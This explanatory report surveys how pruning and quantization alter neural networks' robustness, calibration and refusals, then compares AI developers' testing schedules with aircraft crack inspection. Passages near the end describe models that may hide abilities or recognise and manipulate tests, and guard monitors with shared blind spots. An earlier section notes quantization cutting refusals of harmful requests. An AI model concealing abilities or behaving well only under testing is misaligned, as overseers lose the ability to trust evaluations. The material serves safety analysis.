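Chance alone would make about 50 classes look significant, so the result for 30 per cent pruning means little, but the result for 90 per cent is far beyond chance. Some classes did better than the average change, but the losses were larger than the gains. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had a less uneven effect, and affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method.

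Many of the pictures whose answers changed were already difficult for intact networks, which classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test pictures. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20 per cent of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Some of the changed answers were therefore not clear mistakes. Even storing the weights in 16 bits, which barely alters accuracy, changed the usual answer for 2,019 pictures.

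Pruning, or removing weights, can reduce a network's accuracy more on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 5 per cent of its original value. Hooker and colleagues compared pruned and intact networks on the same corrupted pictures. The pruned networks were 8 per cent less accurate when the brightness was changed and 40 per cent less accurate with shot noise, the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light.

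In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. They called this share the network's prune potential and measured it on ordinary and moderately corrupted pictures, retraining each network after every round of pruning.

| Network | Prune potential, ordinary pictures | Prune potential, corrupted pictures |
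|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 looked equally tolerant of lost weights on ordinary pictures, where each needed only 2 per cent of its weights. On corrupted pictures, WRN16-8 needed about 4 per cent and VGG16 needed 19 per cent. For some kinds of noise, ResNet20 needed almost all its weights.

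Pruned networks also seem to use much the same evidence as the original networks. Liebenwein and colleagues hid all but the tenth of each picture's pixels that mattered most to an intact network. Networks pruned from it could still recognise the object confidently, but a separately trained network could not. A pruned network therefore probably keeps the original's shortcuts, such as identifying cows by the grass around them.

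### When compression helps

Compression does not always make a network more fragile. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, compared six compression methods on five networks trained on small pictures in ten classes. Two traditional methods, which prune either gradually during training or once at the end, made the networks worse on corrupted pictures. The other four matched or improved on the intact networks:

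- Two "rewinding" methods train a network, prune it, return to an earlier point in the training schedule and train again. They brought moderate gains on both ordinary and corrupted pictures.
- Two methods never adjust the weights. They start with a large network of random weights and use the training pictures to choose which ones to delete. They brought larger gains on corrupted pictures, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

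Differences in pruning method explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Hooker and colleagues pruned gradually during training, which Diffenderfer and colleagues also found harmful. But Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the whole training schedule after each round of pruning, which closely resembles one of the rewinding methods that Diffenderfer and colleagues found helpful.

The two groups also measured robustness differently. Suppose pruning raises accuracy from 93 to 94 per cent on ordinary pictures and from 75 to 75.5 per cent on corrupted ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues would record a gain of half a point in robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores, and the pruned network is worse on that measure because the gap widens from 18 points to 18.5. They also calculated prune potential separately for each type of corruption, whereas an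 average lets a gain in fog offset a loss under noise.

Diffenderfer and colleagues found that the untrained-weight methods withstood heavy pruning better when the original network was larger. Hooker and colleagues found that the harm was less uneven with ten classes than with 1,000, and suspected that the network had more spare capacity on the simpler task.

When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine kinds of corruption to the training images, the networks regained much of their prune potential, though it remained low for some corruptions they had not trained on. These untrained corruptions were also fairly similar to the nine, since both groups included noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur in use. Diffenderfer and colleagues are more optimistic, but they could not explain why only some methods helped.

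### What average scores hide in language models

The switches between right and wrong answers that Dutta and others found are common in compressed language models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on a particular test. The typical share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these.

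These exchanges make it harder to show that two models are equivalent. If d is the share of questions that only one of the models gets right, and m is the largest difference in accuracy the developer will accept, Singh puts the number of questions needed at about

n = 6.18d/m²

The method uses two tests, one for each direction, and confirms equivalence only if the model passes both. When the models are equally accurate, the chance of passing each test is 80 per cent, the figure Singh gives, but the chance of passing both is only about 60 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent would take nearly 40 per cent more questions. The risk of wrongly confirming equivalence is at most 5 per cent. On the MMLU exam questions, d is typically 0.14, so the formula requires about 2,160 questions to confirm a difference of less than 2 points. With the same d, 250 questions in a less common language could confirm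 only that the difference is below about 6 points. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited stated an acceptable difference in advance.

Long inputs can reveal losses that short tests miss. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Rounding to 8 bits lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. Three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8 to 6.9 points, with larger losses on longer inputs. In one test, models had to find a fact hidden in a long text in one of 26 languages. On this test, one 4-bit method lowered Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 59 points but slightly improved Qwen-2.5 72B's, so size alone does not predict the damage.

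Compression often harms performance more in other languages than in English, but the rarest languages are not always the worst affected. In the same test, the harshest method lowered scores by 14 points in widely written languages other than English and by 8.4 points in rarer ones. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small models. One version of Gemma 4 lost 11.4 points in Arabic, 4.8 in Yoruba and 4.3 in English. The Yoruba score had less room to fall because it started at 23 per cent on a test where guessing earns 10.

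Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, found that quantizing Llama 3.3 70B did no significant extra harm to its performance outside English. But they tested it only in English and Norwegian, and the lack of a significant difference does not establish that two models are equivalent.

### Confidence and refusals

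Compressing a model can lower its accuracy only slightly but make its confidence much less useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lets a model answer only when it is confident enough to keep the error rate below 10 per cent. Rounding a Gemma model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, but the share of questions it could answer under this rule fell from 29 to 6 per cent. The error rate stayed below the limit because the researchers had reset the confidence threshold for the compressed model, and a threshold set on the original model might not have kept it there.

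Calibration does not necessarily deteriorate before accuracy. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), rounding the weights of a 0.6-billion-weight model to 4 bits raised its calibration error from 18 to 33 points, because accuracy fell while confidence stayed about the same. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that calibration also worsened in Mistral and Llama models as researchers removed more attention layers, while accuracy fell slightly. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found average confidence fairly stable after rounding, but calibration can still worsen if accuracy falls.

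The harm may be greatest where a model was already unsure. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Proskurina and others in which 4-bit rounding had the most effect on questions that the original model answered with low confidence. This resembles Hooker's finding that pruning mostly changed models' answers on difficult pictures.

The most serious hidden change for safety may be in which requests a model refuses. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality of the model's writing improved or fell by less than 2 points, but its refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest models had about 7 billion weights, and other language models judged the answers. The paper also cites research suggesting that safety behaviour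 can depend on a small part of a network, so a model could lose some of its safeguards while keeping its general abilities.

Rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. After 4-bit rounding, one was more likely to continue a harmful answer that the researcher had started. Another complied less often with prompts designed to bypass its safety training, but also refused more harmless requests. The third showed no significant change.

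Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random versions raised or lowered the refusal rates somewhat, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. Tolerance of random damage would therefore have been a poor guide to the effect of this particular rounding.

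### A link too loose to rely on

Tolerance of internal damage and tolerance of unfamiliar inputs are linked. Both can depend on a network's spare capacity, and pruning often changes how well a network handles corrupted pictures. The two can coexist, since some networks in *A Winning Hand* became both smaller and more robust. But the link depends heavily on the network, the compression method and the kind of shift in the inputs.

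There is strong evidence that a good score after damage does not guarantee a good score on unfamiliar inputs. VGG16 and WRN16-8 are a clear counterexample, and even Diffenderfer and colleagues, who are the most positive about compression, say that ordinary test accuracy is not enough. The evidence that traditional pruning makes image networks more fragile is fairly good, but it comes mostly from artificial corruptions and older networks. For language models, the evidence of uneven harm is good, but its connection to distribution shift is weaker. A long document or a harmful request need not be unlike the training data, and several studies used only small models.

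These experiments also test damaged networks, whereas the original inference is about intact ones. A direct test would compare many intact networks to see whether those that can lose the most weights also lose the least accuracy under distribution shift, and none of these studies does that. A developer therefore can't yet treat a network's tolerance of pruning as evidence that it will handle unfamiliar inputs well.

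## Can inspection intervals be set for AI systems?

A developer who can't predict how a network will behave can still test it repeatedly. Several AI companies have set schedules for this, and one early schedule closely resembled the inspection rules for aircraft. But the companies mostly test for dangerous new abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These abilities grow as companies build new models, so scheduled tests for them may reveal little about a model already in use.

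### A fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improved methods. The three-month rule covered gains from changes made after the main training, such as better tools or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

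Anthropic designed the tests with the aim that a model would trigger them at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. The effective compute of a model just below the trigger point could then increase fourfold before the next test and still be only two thirds of the dangerous level. The remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests.

In the inequality T + R < W, the sixfold buffer corresponds to the warning time and the fourfold increase to the interval. If effective compute grows by a steady percentage, the interval takes up ln 4/ln 6, or 77 per cent, of the warning time. The Air Force's rule for cracks allows at most half, which here would mean testing after every 2.4-fold increase. The compute rule alone therefore guaranteed Anthropic one test inside the buffer, compared with two under the Air Force's rule.

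Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace the old buffer would last 9.8 months and the fourfold interval 7.6, leaving 2.2 months to respond. The three-month tests would have added further chances to detect a problem. The policy also considers a case in which AI helps double the pace of progress, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. The buffer would then last 4.9 months and leave only 1.1 months to respond. A schedule measured in compute speeds up with progress, but people may not be able to analyse the results and strengthen the safeguards any faster.

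### Why the numbers changed

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the delay had improved them. Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and it dropped the figure because its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

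Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the six-month rule and explained that the interval was set in calendar time because there was no measure of how much fine-tuning and similar methods had improved a model. Six months was a compromise between frequent and careful testing, not an estimate of how long a model would take to become dangerous. The policy did ask staff to forecast informally how test results would change before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible could also allow less than a fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were ready, much as an engineer might bring forward the next inspection of a growing crack.

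In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced this schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months. These describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, the test results and the safeguards. Under the July 2026 version, the company must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

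Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for the rewrite that bear on inspection. First, its models had approached some danger thresholds, but its tests could not determine whether they had crossed them. Second, it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This is like receiving the results of an aircraft inspection after the next one is due.

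Anthropic's commitment to pause after a bad result has also become more conditional. The 2023 policy required the company to pause training if a model triggered a test before the next safeguards were ready. The current policy commits it to delay only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, though it may still choose to pause at other times. The policy also adds public safety goals, but GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that these are not "hard commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the changes partly by arguing that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

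### Tests triggered by events

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with policies of this general kind. Their early schedules differed. In December 2023 OpenAI chose to test after every twofold increase in effective compute, while in May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that it would test often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. That is the right aim for an inspection interval, but to calculate one the company would have needed to know how quickly the danger could grow.

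Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its main assessments to releases. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses a later version only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. An "alert threshold" is meant to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next assessment, and the company may lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also based on releases, and covers new or updated systems that could plausibly cross one of its danger thresholds.

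Regulators mostly don't set an inspection interval either. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a plan suited to the risks. The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, normally 15 days after the supplier learns of one and shorter for the gravest cases. These deadlines apply only to known failures, so they don't guarantee that anyone will notice warning signs beforehand.

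The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different system for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effect on safety. If the manufacturer later retrains the device within the approved limits, it doesn't have to apply again. The device is therefore tested at each planned change, which makes sense for a product that doesn't change on its own.

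The patients monitored by the Michigan sepsis alert changed in 2020 while its software stayed the same, so no release or planned change would have prompted a test. The operator would have needed to monitor the alert in use. Its problems developed within about a month, so a test every six months could have come much too late. The seven faults in Anthropic's services described earlier lasted between 4 and 34 days, and all of them could have fallen between two such tests.

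### How far abilities grow in six months

METR's time horizon gives the clearest example of how much can change between tests. If the length of task that models can do doubles every d months, it grows over an interval of T months by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days for models released since 2024, while the doubling time since 2019 was closer to seven months.

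| Interval between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 40-hour tasks, and developers set their alarm at 10 hours. The length of task it can do must double twice to get from the alarm to the danger level. If it doubles every four months, that takes eight months, so a six-month inspection interval and a month of testing leave one month to spare. If it doubles every 89 days, that takes 178 days, slightly less than the six-month interval even before testing. A developer who relies on last year's growth rate can therefore miss the danger even after measuring the alarm level perfectly.

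This calculation applies to successive models and does not show any one released model getting better or worse at its job. The table is more like a record of how much heavier each year's new lorries are. Such a record helps a bridge owner decide when to reconsider the bridge's weight limit, but it doesn't help a lorry owner decide when to check the brakes.

People can still find new uses for a model with fixed weights by giving it better tools, writing better prompts or fine-tuning a copy. Anthropic's three-month and six-month rules were partly meant to catch this. Setting an interval for a released model would require knowing how quickly those methods improve, and Anthropic had no measure of that.

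### How the schedules compare with crack inspection

Crack inspection needs a measurable precursor, a growth law, a known critical size, a detector that finds cracks well before they reach that size, and evidence that rules out other causes of failure. Of these requirements, the AI schedules best meet the first. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as an early sign that a model might later automate AI research. If developers test for such a sign well below the dangerous level, they may have time to prepare. For biological weapons, the signs have become less useful because Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests. The company says that it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them isn't strong evidence of high risk either.

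The growth law for AI models is weaker than the Paris law because its doubling time comes from a fairly short history, not controlled tests, and depends on how much companies spend and which methods they invent. It is reasonable for planning over a few months. But a particular dangerous skill may not appear smoothly even if average scores improve smoothly, and Anthropic warned in 2024 that it might need better quantitative predictions if abilities stopped improving so steadily.

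Critical size is even harder to set. Just as the length at which a crack becomes dangerous depends on the toughness of the metal, the level at which an AI ability becomes dangerous depends on the defences around it. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous if defenders have already fixed them. Choosing a level is difficult even for one company. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to contribute to a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic changed the definition in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

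### Limits of the detector

A test can't measure a model's ability precisely once the model can do most of its hardest tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". If horizons double every four months, a later model could reach 45 hours after half a year and get much the same estimate. In the example above, developers could still detect the 10-hour alarm level, but not how close a model was to 40 hours. Harder tasks would help, but timing skilled people on week-long tasks is slow.

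Tests can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it can perform, which gives a false negative. Its later review found that some tests had left out basic methods of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Those tests resemble the pencil-shaped probe, which misses cracks that a fitted probe would find. AI developers have no settled equivalent of the Air Force's detectable crack size.

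A model that recognises a test may behave well only while someone is testing it. The 2023 policy warned that a future model might conceal its abilities, and the 2026 policy says that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". More frequent testing doesn't solve this if the model recognises every test, just as ten inspections with the same probe can all miss the same hidden crack. Developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use or measurements inside the network.

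The schedules are also poor at ruling out other ways to fail, because testing more often for known dangers won't reveal one that nobody has listed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that official commitments on AI safety focus too narrowly on malicious users of very advanced systems. From their experience with aircraft and other critical systems, they report that failures came from dangers the requirements had missed or handled badly, and that no modern airliner has crashed because engineers failed to check the software against its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor.

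### Safety cases that don't trust the network

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can seldom understand a learned component well enough to verify how it will behave in every circumstance. They compare fixing a model's problems by further training of the same model to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Instead, they propose adding a guard, a separate component that engineers can understand, which checks the system while it runs and steps in if it leaves safe limits. Nuclear plants have similar protection systems, which limit pressure, temperature and flow without needing a detailed picture of the reactor core. The safety case then rests mainly on the guard.

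This is the strongest of the proposals for systems with a simple, measurable safe state, such as a robot arm that must stay inside a fence. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because no instrument measures whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous, so the guard is usually another neural network. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests and the guard misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in 100,000 requests. If a tenth of the dangerous answers lie in a blind spot that both networks share, one gets through about once in 9,200 requests.

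*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and others, 2024) proposes keeping the safety case connected to current evidence. Developers attach a measurable indicator to each important claim, a practice borrowed from self-driving cars. For example, a claim that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack might depend on its score in a hacking test staying below a set level. If the score rises above that level, software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and people decide what to do. This could save weeks of searching through documents. But the paper leaves open whether the original argument was correct. The system can shorten the response, R, and the time between checks, T, but it can't provide warning time if the chosen indicator doesn't change before the failure.

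The National Academies report of 2025 also calls for safety work to continue after release, in a cycle where developers detect new things, collect examples, retrain the system and test it again. This is necessary because in what the report calls an open world, a car will eventually encounter a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its developers collected the training data. Detection is the least reliable step, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task and may fail to detect a new object that differs in other ways.

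More sceptical critics doubt that any of this is enough for the most powerful models. The engineer in the MIRI essay argues that a mature industry does not start an operation whose safety it can't guarantee with the required confidence, and favours an international agreement not to build AI far more capable than people. The essay also notes that no major AI company was known to have published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. Whether this justifies a halt depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which is much more disputed than the state of testing. The engineer and Anthropic largely agree about testing, since the company says that the science of evaluation is too undeveloped to give conclusive answers.

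### What can replace warning time

If a system may fail without notice, its operator can try to make failure rare or limit the harm, for example by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. A self-driving lorry might run only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. This assumes that the lorry was tested well in those conditions and can detect when they no longer hold. Its satellite position reliably shows when it has left the motorway, but a camera that uses a neural network to detect fog will sometimes be wrong. The National Academies report points out that such mistakes can themselves threaten safety.

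Restrictions are most convincing when engineers know where the dangerous region starts, as they did for the robot whose collisions nearly disappeared once they capped the distance to its goal. A general-purpose language model has no comparable boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby note that its developer usually doesn't know what systems other companies will build with it, so those companies have to do much of the work.

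A fallback takes over when the main system fails or becomes uncertain. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead and slows down to get a better view. This assumes that the car can detect when it is uncertain and that slowing down is safe on that road. A human fallback also needs enough people. Waymo's remote assistants could handle small power cuts but not one that affected hundreds of cars at once.

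Staged release means giving a system to a few users before everyone else, so that problems affect fewer people. It works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million requests. A trial with 100,000 requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing one, and the developer would need around three million requests for a 95 per cent chance. At ten million requests a day, full release would produce about ten dangerous answers a day. A trial can also miss problems if the first users differ from later ones, or if a problem appears only at full scale, as the backlog did in San Francisco.

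Rollback means returning to an earlier version. In 2025 Anthropic planned, as a last resort, to withdraw a model that needed stronger safeguards and replace it with a less capable one. Rollback is quick if the old version is still available and is safe under present conditions. It would not have helped the sepsis alert, because the patients had changed. Somebody must also notice the problem before the harm is done.

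In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested fixing any newly discovered flaw that could enable catastrophic harm within half the time in which that harm could realistically occur. This is close to the Air Force's rule for cracks, which uses the same fraction, but the Air Force can calculate the full time from a growth law. If someone has stolen or published a model's weights, the developer can't fix the copies that other people hold, however quickly it acts.
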